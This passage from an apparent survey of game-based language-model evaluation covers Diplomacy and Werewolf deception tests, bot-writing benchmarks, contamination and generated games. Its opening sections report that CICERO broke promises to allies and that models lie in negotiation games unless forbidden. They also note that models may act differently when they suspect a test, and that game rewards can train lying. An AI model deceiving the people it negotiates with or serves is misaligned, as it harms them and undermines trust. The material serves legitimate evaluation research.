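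Diplomacy allows a stricter check. Players negotiate and then reveal their written orders simultaneously, so an evaluator can compare each promise with the move that followed. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, reports that Meta's CICERO broke promises to allies, although its designers meant it never to backstab them intentionally. Cross also writes that CICERO never intended to keep these promises, which is harder to establish because a player may promise support sincerely and change its plan after hearing from somebody else. To tell whether a promise was false from the start, the evaluator has to record the player's planned move when it makes the promise and check whether the two conflict.

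He and colleagues apply a simpler version of this check to ordinary language models by counting how often a model that calls for a vote against a player then votes against that player itself. Another of their games, Sheriff of Nottingham, lets players negotiate and offer bribes before an inspection.

### Testing willingness with an honesty instruction

An evaluator can learn more by running a negotiation game under two prompts, one neutral and one that forbids false statements, with the same starting positions and opponents. Suppose 20% of a model's checkable statements are false under the neutral prompt and 4% under the second. The 4% is a rough estimate of how often the model is mistaken. The 16-point difference suggests that the model will lie in this game if nobody forbids it, and that it stops when told to.

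If the figure stays at 20% under the honesty instruction, the model may be ignoring the instruction or losing track of the facts. The second is plausible, because about 58% of the illegal moves in Age of LLM came from mistaken beliefs about the board, such as the belief that a unit still existed when it didn't. The evaluator can tell the two apart by checking whom each false statement helps. Honest mistakes should hurt the speaker about as often as they help, while lies should mostly help the speaker.

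This comparison still concerns behaviour in a game, where a model may treat bluffing as part of playing or suspect that it is being tested. The evaluator should therefore repeat it in a setting that looks like ordinary work, such as negotiating a delivery date for a customer.

### Is Werewolf a safe place to study manipulation?

Kelly, writing for Google, argues that Werewolf is a secure environment for safety research. The game tests whether a model can detect manipulation and how well it can manipulate others, without the consequences of a real deployment. This is a good argument for using a game, since a successful lie harms only other players in a simulation. A developer who learns that a new model can coordinate a lie over several days can also take precautions before releasing it.

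But the test doesn't measure how often the released model would use this ability, so no Werewolf score, high or low, proves that the model is dishonest or safe. Google also hopes the research will help build agents that protect people from bad actors, but a model that detects Werewolves well could be much less reliable where deception is rarer. Villagers know that exactly two of the eight players are Werewolves. Suppose a model correctly suspects 80% of Werewolves and wrongly suspects 20% of innocent players. When it plays a villager, about 62% of its suspicions would be right. If it screened messages with the same error rates, and one message in a hundred was deceptive, only about 4% of its suspicions would be right.

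The safety argument also depends on how developers use the results. He and colleagues point out that outcomes decided by a game's rules could serve as training rewards. Rewarding a model for winning as a Werewolf trains it to lie more effectively, and it might use that skill outside games.

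## Letting models write the program that plays

A language model can also compete by writing a program, or bot, that plays the matches in its place. In a program-writing evaluation, the model gets the rules of the game, a coding environment and limited time.

### What the format changes

When a model writes a program that plays the game, each game costs little because the evaluator pays for the model only while it is writing. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had eight models write programs for six games over 25,200 rounds. At the usual 1,000 games a round, that is about 25 million games. By comparison, a thousand games of chess could cost $15,000 if GPT-5.6-Sol chose every move.

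The evaluator can also catch broken programs before they play. In LLM Skirmish (2026), where models write scripts for a strategy game, a model whose script fails the initial check gets the error message and up to three attempts to fix the script. *ProxyWar* (2026) also includes testing and repair before its tournaments. CodeClash is stricter. A model whose program doesn't run loses the round, unless its opponent's program is broken too.

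Having a model write the program that plays tests software engineering, use of practice games and time management more than skill at the game. A model that plays chess badly may still write a program that searches thousands of positions a second, while one that understands the game well may run out of time with code that doesn't compile. The program can't consult the model when an opponent does something unexpected, so the model has to plan for surprises when writing it.

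### An hour to write a StarCraft bot

*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a bot for StarCraft: Brood War, a real-time war game in which both sides gather resources, build armies and fight. The model starts with a skeleton bot that only mines, the source code of three simple demonstration bots, and two code libraries for simulating combat and analysing maps. It can compile its code, play practice games and read reports on them. When the hour ends, the harness takes whatever is in the bot's folder, so a model halfway through a rewrite may submit a broken bot.

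*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tested nine models in October 2026, following version 0.1 in September. Each model wrote five bots in separate runs. Every bot played 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents, which were ten bots written by people and three demonstration bots. A model's score is the percentage of games its bots won.

GPT-6 Astra came first, and GPT-6.1 Sol came second at just over a tenth of Astra's cost per run. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 nearly tied behind them, with scores between 37 and 39. Against the three best human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, Astra won only 7% of its games, or about 19 out of 270. The one-hour limit may explain part of this gap, so the result doesn't show how well Astra could do with a week. But McPheeters notes that real tournaments between human-written bots are considerably harder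 than these matches on three two-player maps.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra, Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Meta's Muse Wonder Full, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna rarely or never played them. But this is a correlation across nine models, and a model that quickly writes a decent bot also has more time for hard practice. Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots. An evaluator could test whether strong opponents help by giving the same model strong opponents in some runs and weak ones in others.

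The practice opponents are the same 13 bots that determine the score, so a model could do well by finding weaknesses in those bots without writing a bot that would beat other opponents. Using a few opponents only for scoring would reveal this.

### Which comparisons the change of harness rules out

McPheeters changed much more than the harness between the two versions.

| | Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
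|---|---|---|
| Models | 10 | 9 |
| Harness | The same for every model | Each maker's own coding tool |
| Reasoning effort | High | The highest each model offers |
| Opponents | 12 fixed bots and all the other models' bots | 13 fixed bots |
| Games per pair | 6 | 18 |
| Score | Elo rating converted to a 0–100 scale | Percentage of games won |

Scores from versions 0.1 and 0.2 are not comparable. Version 0.1 gives 0 to the weakest demonstration bot and 100 to Stardust. Suppose the weakest demonstration bot won 10% of its games against the fixed opponents, Stardust won 85% and a model's bot won 55%. Version 0.1 would give the model 100 × (55 − 10)/(85 − 10), or 60 points, whereas version 0.2 would give it 55.

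Changes in rank are hard to explain too. Astra and Opus 5.5 were nearly tied in version 0.1, but Astra was well ahead in version 0.2. Astra may have benefited more from extra reasoning, or OpenAI's tool, Codex, may suit this task better than Anthropic's Claude Code. The change of opponents may also have contributed, and the results don't show how much each factor mattered.

Version 0.2 also can't establish that Astra is a better model than Opus, because the two ran in different tools. It compares each model together with its tool, which is useful to a developer who would buy both. Comparisons within one tool, such as Astra against Sol in Codex or Opus 5.5 against Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, better isolate the differences between models.

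An evaluator who needs both kinds of comparison can run two leagues. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) ranks models in a common, minimal harness separately from commercial coding tools. It also enters the best of the minimal agents in the commercial league, which links the two.

### CodeClash and learning from defeat

CodeClash tests whether models can keep improving a program. It shares three authors with SWE-bench, a widely used test of fixing real software bugs. Two models play a tournament of 15 rounds, and in each round, each model can issue up to 30 commands to edit its code before their programs compete. Unlike a one-hour time limit, this limit doesn't penalise slow models. The models can read records of past games but not each other's code. They keep nothing from earlier rounds except what they have saved in their files.

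Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished first with an Elo rating of 1389, ahead of GPT-5 on 1360 and o3 on 1343. The gap between the first two is only slightly larger than its standard error. The order also varied by game. GPT-5 came first at poker, while Sonnet 4.5 came fourth.

These ratings exaggerate differences between programs, because whichever program wins more games wins the whole round. A program with a 55% chance of winning each game would win over 99.9% of rounds of 1,000 games. Successive rounds are also closely related, since each program builds on the previous one. Yang and colleagues therefore fitted the ratings to whole tournaments instead of counting every round as a separate result.

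Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to an inability to rethink a failed strategy. Part of it would occur anyway, because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a stronger opponent.

The group also had GPT-5 judge how the models went about coding. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human reviewers in 88–94% of cases, depending on the question. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, and o3 did so in about 20%. In almost 80% of rounds, nothing o3 had read or tested justified its edits, yet it finished third. A high rating is therefore poor evidence of careful engineering. It is also poor evidence of tidy code, since Sonnet 4.5 created over 30 files per tournament and never reused most of them, while o3 created fewer than five.

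Fu and colleagues measure improvement separately from initial strength. They play each version of a program against every version from every round, then fit a straight line to each model's average results across rounds. If a model's four versions win 30%, 45%, 50% and 55% of their games, the line rises by eight percentage points a round. Models with strong first versions did not always improve fastest. This is partly expected because a weak first version leaves more room for improvement.

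### Programs written by people

*CodeClash*'s summary states that top models "lose every round against expert human programmers". The evidence is that Sonnet 4.5 failed to win a round against one human-written bot. The revised version, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, repeats the claim but also includes a broader test with very different results.

In this test, a model starts against the weakest human-written program and moves up a ladder of stronger ones. It gets seven rounds against each opponent and must win the last one to advance. The ladders contain 58 human-written programs for RobotRumble, a battle between teams of robots, and 264 for Core War, in which programs try to disable each other in a shared memory. The table gives the position, counting up from the weakest, of the highest opponent each model beat in its best of five attempts.

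| Model | RobotRumble league rating | RobotRumble ladder (of 58) | Core War league rating | Core War ladder (of 264) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1423 | 43 | 1641 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1293 | 51 | 1199 | 201 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1092 | 57 | 926 | 260 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1044 | 54 | 1043 | 233 |

GPT-5 mini beat all but the strongest human program in RobotRumble, so it is too broad to say that models lose every round. Yang and colleagues describe the ladder and league rankings as broadly consistent, but for these four models the order is almost reversed. One reason may be that a single bad final round ends a climb, which makes the ladder sensitive to luck. When the group gave three of the models a harness with more features, no score moved by more than two places.

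*Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis and Goel, 2025) found a clearer human advantage in a delivery game, where programs bid for parcels and then plan routes for their vehicles. Forty model-written programs competed with 17 human-written ones, including 12 by students from a 2020 course, before AI coding assistants could have helped them. Students' programs took the top five places in all 12 tournaments, and 33 of the 40 model-written programs lost to very simple baselines. The models' code ran without syntax errors, so checking that a program works reveals little about how well it competes. When the researchers asked the best-performing model to improve the winning student's program, the revised version dropped to tenth place.

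The students had two to three weeks. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, so these results and the CodeClash ratings describe models from 2025. The CodeClash repository has since gained more games, including supply-chain negotiation and a cyber-defence simulation.

### Poker bots

In Husky Hold'em Bench, Kumar and colleagues have models develop poker bots through five stages of refinement. The bots then play at six-player tables. Their score is the net money they win, according to the project's code page, *huskyholdem bench*. Claude 4 Sonnet came first. The leading models tended to write balanced or aggressive bots, while lower-ranking models wrote more defensive ones.

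CodeClash uses the same poker software for two-player matches, and Claude 4 Sonnet came fifth of eight there. The two results are compatible because the opponents and scoring differ. A bot can win a lot of money by exploiting one very weak player at a full table, whereas CodeClash counts only which bot won the round.

### Why each model should write several programs

Extra games measure one program more precisely, but they don't show whether it is typical of the model that wrote it. If a model's programs have true win rates with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, the standard error of its estimated average is

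√(7²/k + 50²/N)

where k is the number of programs, N is the total number of games, and 50 is the approximate standard deviation of a single game in percentage points. With one program and 2,000 games, the standard error is 7.1 points. With 20 programs playing 100 games each, it falls to 1.9, although the total number of games is the same.

In StarSkirmish, Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart, while the averages of Gemini, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 fell within two points of one another. Gemini could have finished clearly ahead of the other two or clearly behind them, depending on which bot it happened to write. The spread was 9 points for Astra and 8 for Opus, but much of that could be luck in the games, because the best and worst of five equally strong bots playing 234 games each would typically end up about 7 points apart. Given how much their scores varied, distinguishing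 Gemini from Opus would take roughly 70 runs each if the true gap were two points.

The range was even wider in LLM Skirmish, which replayed all 125 scripts from its tournaments against one another. Win rates for Grok 4.1 Fast's scripts ranged from 6.5% to 75%, a larger spread than the 59-point gap between the first and last models in the tournament standings. Some of that spread may be because the scripts came from different rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's first-round scripts won 70% of their games and its later ones only 15%, possibly because it filled its prompt with too many old results or because the harness suited it badly.

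Ordinary coding tests have the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that scores from single runs on a version of SWE-bench varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs, and a one-point improvement about 36.

Evaluators should also report the average score of a model's programs instead of the best score, unless users could test several programs and keep the best. Suppose two models both average 40%, but one model's programs have a standard deviation of 3 points and the other's 8. The best of five programs would score about 43% for the first model and 49% for the second, so ranking by the best score would put the less consistent model ahead even though their averages are equal.

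## Generating games that no model has seen

Evaluators can generate new games to avoid the contamination that affects famous ones such as chess and poker. This takes work, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much contamination raises scores.

### How much contamination raises scores

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested whether models do worse on new problems than on those in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They had people write 1,205 problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and did not publish them. The new problems were no harder for people, who solved an average of 4.4 of them in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 of the old ones, and could hardly tell the two sets apart. Some models, especially those in the Phi and Mistral families, were still up to 8% less accurate on the new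 set.

The leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because strong models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test, though their makers may instead have filtered the training data better. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between its two scores, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for only its largest model.

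GSM1k could reveal that a model had memorised particular questions. In February 2026, Spiesberger and colleagues studied "soft" contamination, in which the training data contains a test problem in different words. They found equivalents of every problem in one programming test. They also searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for problems from CodeForces, a harder set from programming competitions, and found equivalents of at least 76% of them. Five filtering methods combined removed only 11% of the matching pairs.

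They then measured how such examples affect scores. They took 250 questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and generated four variants of each of 125 of them. They gave three small models extra training on 10,000 examples, once with these 500 variants and once without. Training with the variants raised scores by 10 to 11 percentage points on the other 125 questions, which had no variants in the training data.

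The experiment has some weaknesses. Part of the gain for Olmo 3, one of the three models, came from a fall in the score of the version trained without variants. The variants made up 5% of the extra training data, which may be more than is usual for a single test. Olmo 3 did not improve on a related detective test, but its score there was close to chance. A similar experiment in programming raised scores on a second test from 55% to 67%, so the benefit is not always confined to one benchmark. The main result still matters for any defence against contamination, because the models improved on questions they had never seen in any form.

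### Defences and their weaknesses

A secret test set prevents a model from memorising the questions as long as it stays secret. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to the companies that run them. They believed that companies don't usually train on such requests, but held back a few problems in case of a leak. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test for errors. If the questions resemble public ones, soft contamination can still raise scores.

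An evaluator can instead use questions published after a model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, keeps adding problems for this purpose. But a new problem may have the same solution as an old one. Each new model also requires a new batch of questions, which may be easier or harder than the last.

Rewriting old questions takes less work than generating new games. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the numbers in GSM8K problems and found 6% more logical errors from the small model Gemma 2 2B, but only about 1% more from GPT-4o. Changing the numbers catches only memorised answers, because a model that has learned the method for a problem can apply it to any numbers. Changing the words and keeping the numbers can miss memorised answers, because the answer stays the same. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) reworded all 1,319 GSM8K test questions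 in this way and treats the result as a harder form of contamination, which word-for-word memory cannot match directly.

A more drastic rewrite moves the problem into an unfamiliar language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) asked models to write 80 programs in Python and then in five obscure programming languages. The best models wrote every Python program correctly, but the best result in any of the obscure languages was 11%. The inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and one uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. A low score could therefore reflect the difficulty of the language as well as the model's lack of practice.

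Procedural generation can supply any number of new tasks, and the evaluator can create them after the model is finished. But the tasks may resemble one another, since they all come from one program, and many may be broken or dull. GENSTRAT, the generator of betting games by Shadarevian and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt so far to deal with both problems.

### From a seed to a betting game

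The seed is a whole number that determines every random choice the generator makes, so anyone with the seed and the settings can recreate the game exactly. The generator first picks the phases of the game, such as betting, auctions and simultaneous moves, and the order in which they can occur. It then chooses the deck, the hand size, the scoring and the conditions that trigger special events. Each building block has an English description, and the generator joins these descriptions into a rulebook.

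Random combinations often produce bad games. The program therefore plays each candidate 2,000 times with random moves and rejects it if

- a player makes more than ten moves on average;
- one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner;
- more than 40% of the conditions are almost always or almost never met;
- more than 20% of the phases occur in fewer than 5% of deals;
- some branch of the rules can never occur.

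Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 of these for variety, repeatedly adding the game that differed most from those already chosen. This covers a wide range with few games, but it favours unusual ones, so the average over the 50 doesn't represent a typical game from the generator.

Game 4643 is one of the more complex games. The deck has eight cards: the 10, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. Each player starts with ten chips, pays three into the pot and receives three cards. Certain hands give a player a hidden role and a look at one of the opponent's cards. Players can bet any amount in the first round of betting but only one chip in the second. Between the rounds, each player may peek at another card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip, and then both draw a card. Later phases can include a secret choice between "Press", "Hold" and "Bluff" and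 a swap of random cards. The higher total wins, after adding three points for a pair of jacks and subtracting three for each king.

A king is therefore worth 13 − 3 = 10 points, the same as a ten. Two kings and a queen score 32, while two jacks and a queen score 37, although the kings would win in poker. In the second round, each player can also work out the opponent's whole hand by elimination, because the players start with six of the eight cards and the draw between rounds uses up the other two. The rulebook doesn't mention this, and a model couldn't learn either fact from a poker guide.

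### Five measures of difficulty

Shadarevian and colleagues measured the 50 games on five scales, using simple simulated players instead of language models.

| Measure | A game scores high if |
|---|---|
| State space | players can find themselves in many different situations |
| Temporal contingency | the best action depends heavily on unseen cards and later play |
| Opponent dependence | the best action depends heavily on the opponent's strategy |
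| Private information | a player who planned without considering its own cards would lose many chips |
| Precision | a slightly wrong choice, such as betting one step too much, is expensive |

Temporal contingency mattered most for telling models apart, but its name can mislead. A one-move game in which a player guesses how a hidden coin has landed, and wins or loses one chip, gets the highest score for temporal contingency because the best guess depends entirely on the coin. Yet the game involves no planning. Shadarevian and colleagues give a version of this example and acknowledge that the measure doesn't separate planning from hidden information. A model that does well on games with high temporal contingency may therefore be better at planning or at estimating what it can't see.

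### Paired deals and the rating formula

Each model receives the full rulebook and, at every turn, a list of legal actions. If the harness can't parse a reply, it plays a random legal move, which happened in at most 0.33% of any model's moves. A match is a single deal, and models get no information about their opponent's identity or earlier deals. Each deal is played twice, with the models swapping seats for the second game, as in some poker tests.

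The result of a match is the chip margin, which is one model's gain minus the other's. If model A wins 3 chips from model B, the margin is +6, because B has lost 3. If A then loses 2 chips from the other seat, the margin is −4, and the pair averages +1. The ratings come from fitting

y = α_i − α_j + ε

to all the margins. Here y is the margin in a match between models i and j, α_i and α_j are their ratings, and ε is the part due to luck. The ratings of all the models add up to zero.

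Suppose three models, A, B and C, play each other, with the same number of games for each pair. On average, A beats B by 0.9, B beats C by 1.5 and A beats C by 3.0. With this schedule, each model's best-fitting rating is its total margin divided by the number of models. A gets (0.9 + 3.0)/3 = 1.3, B gets (−0.9 + 1.5)/3 = 0.2 and C gets (−1.5 − 3.0)/3 = −1.5. The differences between these ratings are the predicted margins, 1.1, 1.7 and 2.8, which are close to the actual ones.

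Shadarevian and colleagues report ratings in "chips per game", but a one-point difference means the better model takes only half a chip from the other per deal, because the margin counts both the better model's gain and the other's loss.

### Results for twelve models

Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September. Together they played 40,412 matches.

| Model | Rating, all 50 games | 95% interval | Rating, eight hardest games |
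|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 | +1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 | +0.11 |
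| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 | −1.07 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 | −4.05 |

The intervals of the top four overlap, and Astra's first place is especially uncertain. Astra played only four opponents. It almost exactly broke even with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it beat Llama by about as much as they did. Its higher rating comes from 100 pairs of deals against Claude Fable 5.1, which it beat by an average margin of 0.84. Without those games, and with the other ratings unchanged, Astra's rating would be about +0.63, level with the next three.

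On the eight hardest games, the distance between the best and worst models grew from 3.3 to 5.6, a factor of 1.7. Part of this growth comes from how Shadarevian and colleagues defined difficulty. They based it partly on how strongly each measure affected the gaps between models, so the "hardest" games were likely to show large gaps. When they chose the eight games by temporal contingency alone, which uses no results from language models, the factor was 1.6. The harder games also tend to have higher stakes, and after the group adjusted for the size of the typical win or loss in each game, the factor fell to 1.35. Harder games therefore separate the models better, but by less than a factor of 1.7.

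The models' ranking also depends on what counts as success. When the group counted wins instead of chips, the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.77 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Counting wins favours models that often win a little and occasionally lose a lot. Chips are the fairer measure here, because the prompt told the models to maximise their expected chips.

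In all four model families tested, the version with the larger reasoning budget won more chips. The gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that result came from just three games.

### Comparison with perfect play

The group was also able to compute a Nash equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games. Five leading models roughly broke even against equilibrium play, losing an average of 0.004 chips a deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. Mistakes therefore lost chips in these games, and the leading models made very few of them.

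In 24 of these games, the group also checked individual decisions. Astra chose an action that was optimal against equilibrium play 99.1% of the time. The leading models overall did so 98% of the time in the easiest third of the games and 93% in the hardest third, where only two games were small enough to check. Most of the unsolved games are too large to solve on one machine, and they include the games on which the models differ most.

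As in hold'em, a model that breaks even against an equilibrium may still be predictable. When the group repeated identical prompts at points where perfect play requires mixing actions at random, Astra nearly always gave the same answer. Unlike in the hold'em tests, the group could calculate how much an opponent would gain by exploiting such habits, and for the top models it was only about 0.06 chips a deal. That estimate assumes perfect play everywhere else, so the models' total exploitability may be higher.

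Game 4968, a three-card game in which everyone knows who holds the queen, shows why perfect play doesn't guarantee first place in a league. At equilibrium, a player with the jack should bluff 9 times out of 13. Astra calculated this and bluffed against Llama, but Llama called every time it held the queen, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff and had a rating of −0.95 in that game. GPT-5.4 calculated the same equilibrium but always folded the queen, which happened to be right because its opponents almost never bluffed.

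### Testing the ranking on other games

If GENSTRAT measures something more general than skill at 50 particular games, its ranking of models should predict their results on other games. The researchers recorded predictions for ten new games from the same generator before any model played them. The rank correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.96 on these games and 0.83 on ten generated card games without betting.

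The group also built six games of other kinds: three card games, a board game on hexagons, a market and a contract negotiation. The correlation with the original ranking ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for single games and was 0.95 for the average over all six.

GENSTRAT could correlate highly with the six games simply because better models are better at everything. To test this, the group used LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes for the answers they prefer. LMArena's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with results on the six games. After the group controlled for LMArena's ranking, the correlation between GENSTRAT and the six games was still 0.90, but with only ten models, the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. LMArena also partly reflects voters' tastes, so a mathematics or programming leaderboard would have been a stricter comparison.

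These correlations also depend on including both very strong and very weak models in the test, and they are less informative about the order at the top. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on the board game but between sixth and eighth on the three new card games. Someone choosing between two leading models for a particular task would learn little from their overall ranks. GENSTRAT provides good evidence that its ranking reflects skill at two-player strategy games in general, but it doesn't test whether that skill extends to tasks that aren't games.

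### What new games rule out

A model can't have memorised the solution to a game that didn't exist when its training ended. It can still apply strategies it learned elsewhere, such as bluffing with a weak hand or comparing the cost of a call with the size of the pot. Shadarevian and colleagues allow this because they want to measure how well a model applies known ideas to a new situation.

The researchers checked whether the leading models were winning merely because they recognised poker. If so, the ranking should be clearest in the games most like poker. They measured how far each game was from two simple forms of poker and found no such pattern after accounting for difficulty.

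Using unseen games gives less protection if developers train on the generator itself. A model trained on 10,000 other seeds would have learned the building blocks and how they usually fit together, even if it had never seen game 4643. Its score would rise in much the same way as the MuSR scores did, on questions that the models had not seen. An evaluator could detect this by comparing results on generated betting games with results on a different family of games, since only the betting game scores should rise.

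### Single deals and faulty rules

The format leaves several abilities untested. All the games have two players, and the models have no memory of earlier deals, so they can't learn an opponent's habits. In a separate test against fixed programs, the models' margin rose by 0.72 chips a game when they were told the program's strategy. The single-deal format may therefore explain why reasoning about the opponent brought no measurable benefit.

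Generated rules also contain mistakes. In 34 of the 50 rulebooks, the text left out or misstated a detail, such as whether a prize card was random. The group and eight AI auditors compared the rulebooks with the game software and found no fault in the software, but later automatic checks found one that had affected about 1% of matches. The group corrected the errors and replayed the games most likely to be affected. The ranking still seems sound, because no model moved by more than one rank and both players had always faced the same mistakes.

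The check most useful to other evaluators has a second language model rebuild the game from the rulebook alone, then compares the two versions in play. To test this check, the group planted rule changes in ten games. It caught 66 of 68 harmful changes and flagged none of the harmless ones. On the real games, it raised 82 alarms, mostly because of errors in the rebuilt versions, so people still had to review the differences.

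### Games invented by a language model

A generator like GENSTRAT can only combine the parts that its designers supplied. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o1 to invent 1,000 two-player games, including their rules and code, for a benchmark called gg-bench. In one of them, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its value to the player's score, while any other number also gives the opponent points for its factors.

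For each game, Verma and colleagues trained opponents by having a program play against itself. They removed games that crashed, ran too long or had no clearly beatable opponent, which left 126. Language models then played 30 rounds of each game against an opponent that another trained program could beat at least 80% of the time. Ordinary models such as GPT-4o won 7–9% of their games, and reasoning models won 31–36%. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones.

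The filters raised the share of number games from 20% to 37% and cut the share of combat games from 31% to 9%, probably because the rules of combat games are harder to program. The benchmark therefore over-represents games that o1 could code reliably.

The games are also limited by what the inventing model knows. When Verma and colleagues had GPT-4o invent the games instead, only ten of 1,000 survived filtering, and eight of those were nearly identical to noughts and crosses. The games by o1 were far more varied, but a model can still reinvent something from its training data without anyone noticing. o1 also finished first among the players, but its lead over the next model, DeepSeek R1, was within the margin of error, so there is no clear sign that it had an advantage in its own games.

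Verma and colleagues checked by hand whether the code matched the rules in ten of the 126 games and found no serious errors. Even if a quarter of the games had serious errors, a sample of ten would include none of them about one time in twenty. GENSTRAT's checks are much stronger, and its designers can raise the difficulty directly. The games in gg-bench are more varied, because the model that invents them isn't restricted to betting or any other fixed set of parts.

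### Checking whether a model has understood the rules

A loss in an unfamiliar game is hard to interpret, because the model may have misunderstood the rules or understood them and planned badly. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested only whether models understood the rules. Four models had to apply the rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers, without trying to win. The games came from the public collection of General Game Playing, an older research programme in which software receives a game's rules as logical formulas and has to play without preparation.

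The best of the four, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave exactly the right position after one move 96% of the time. It listed all the legal moves correctly in 84% of cases, but in only 15% of chess positions. After five moves, it had the position exactly right 73% of the time, or 65% when it also had to choose the moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, but the pattern matters for tests that use long games, because small errors accumulate even when a model handles single moves almost perfectly.

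These games have been public for years, so the models may have seen them. To find out how much that helped, Świechowski and colleagues replaced meaningful names such as "capture" with neutral ones and left the logic unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy after five moves fell from 73% to 64% when the new names were random strings and to 52% when they were unrelated dictionary words. The study calls the overall decline mild, which is fair for Gemini with random strings but not for GPT-OSS 120B, whose accuracy fell from 39% to 8%. An evaluator can apply the same test to any game by renaming its pieces and actions. If a model does much worse afterwards, it was relying on the names' meanings as well as on the rules.

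A model can also follow familiar ideas instead of the rules it is given. In a trading game called Farmers, the published rules accidentally omit that players lose their old goods when they buy or grow a different kind. When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about mistakes in the rules, it pointed out the omission. But when they asked it to apply the rules as written, it behaved as if the missing rule were there. In a match, this error could look like poor strategy. An evaluator can distinguish the two by asking the model to predict the position after each move and comparing its answer with the game software's.

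## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, gives models no rulebook, unlike generated betting games, which come with a full one. A model has to work out what counts as winning as well as how to win.

### A game as the player meets it

Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. People see the grid as a picture, while models receive it as text. Each turn, the player picks one of a few actions, which can include five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), prints the entire prompt for models. The prompt tells the model to win the game and says that its whole reply will be included in the next prompt.

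In the game ls20, the player moves an object around a map and has to discover the goal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains that the object must bring a symbol to a target, and that the symbol has to go through several changes before it matches. The first of the game's seven levels is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

### Building the games and testing them on people

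ARC Prize set up its own game studio. Designers could use only basic ideas, such as objects that persist, simple geometry, gravity and figures that pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program that solved both was half as long as two separate solutions combined.

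The preview in summer 2025 showed how easily a game can fail as a test of reasoning. Developers entered programs in a 30-day contest on three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture and tried those more often. It completed 18 levels but took 255,964 actions. ARC Prize concluded that random search could beat some of the preview games. For the full release, it had programs play at random for up to a million steps and rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts. It was more lenient with tutorial levels, such as the first level of ls20, which random play beats about once in 355 attempts.

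Nearly 500 members of the public then tried 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Each person played a game only once, usually for less than ten minutes. A game qualified if at least two of about ten people finished it. The final benchmark has 135 games:

- 25 public games, which anyone can play;
- 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, which ARC Prize has to send to the companies that run them;
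- 55 fully private games for its annual competition.

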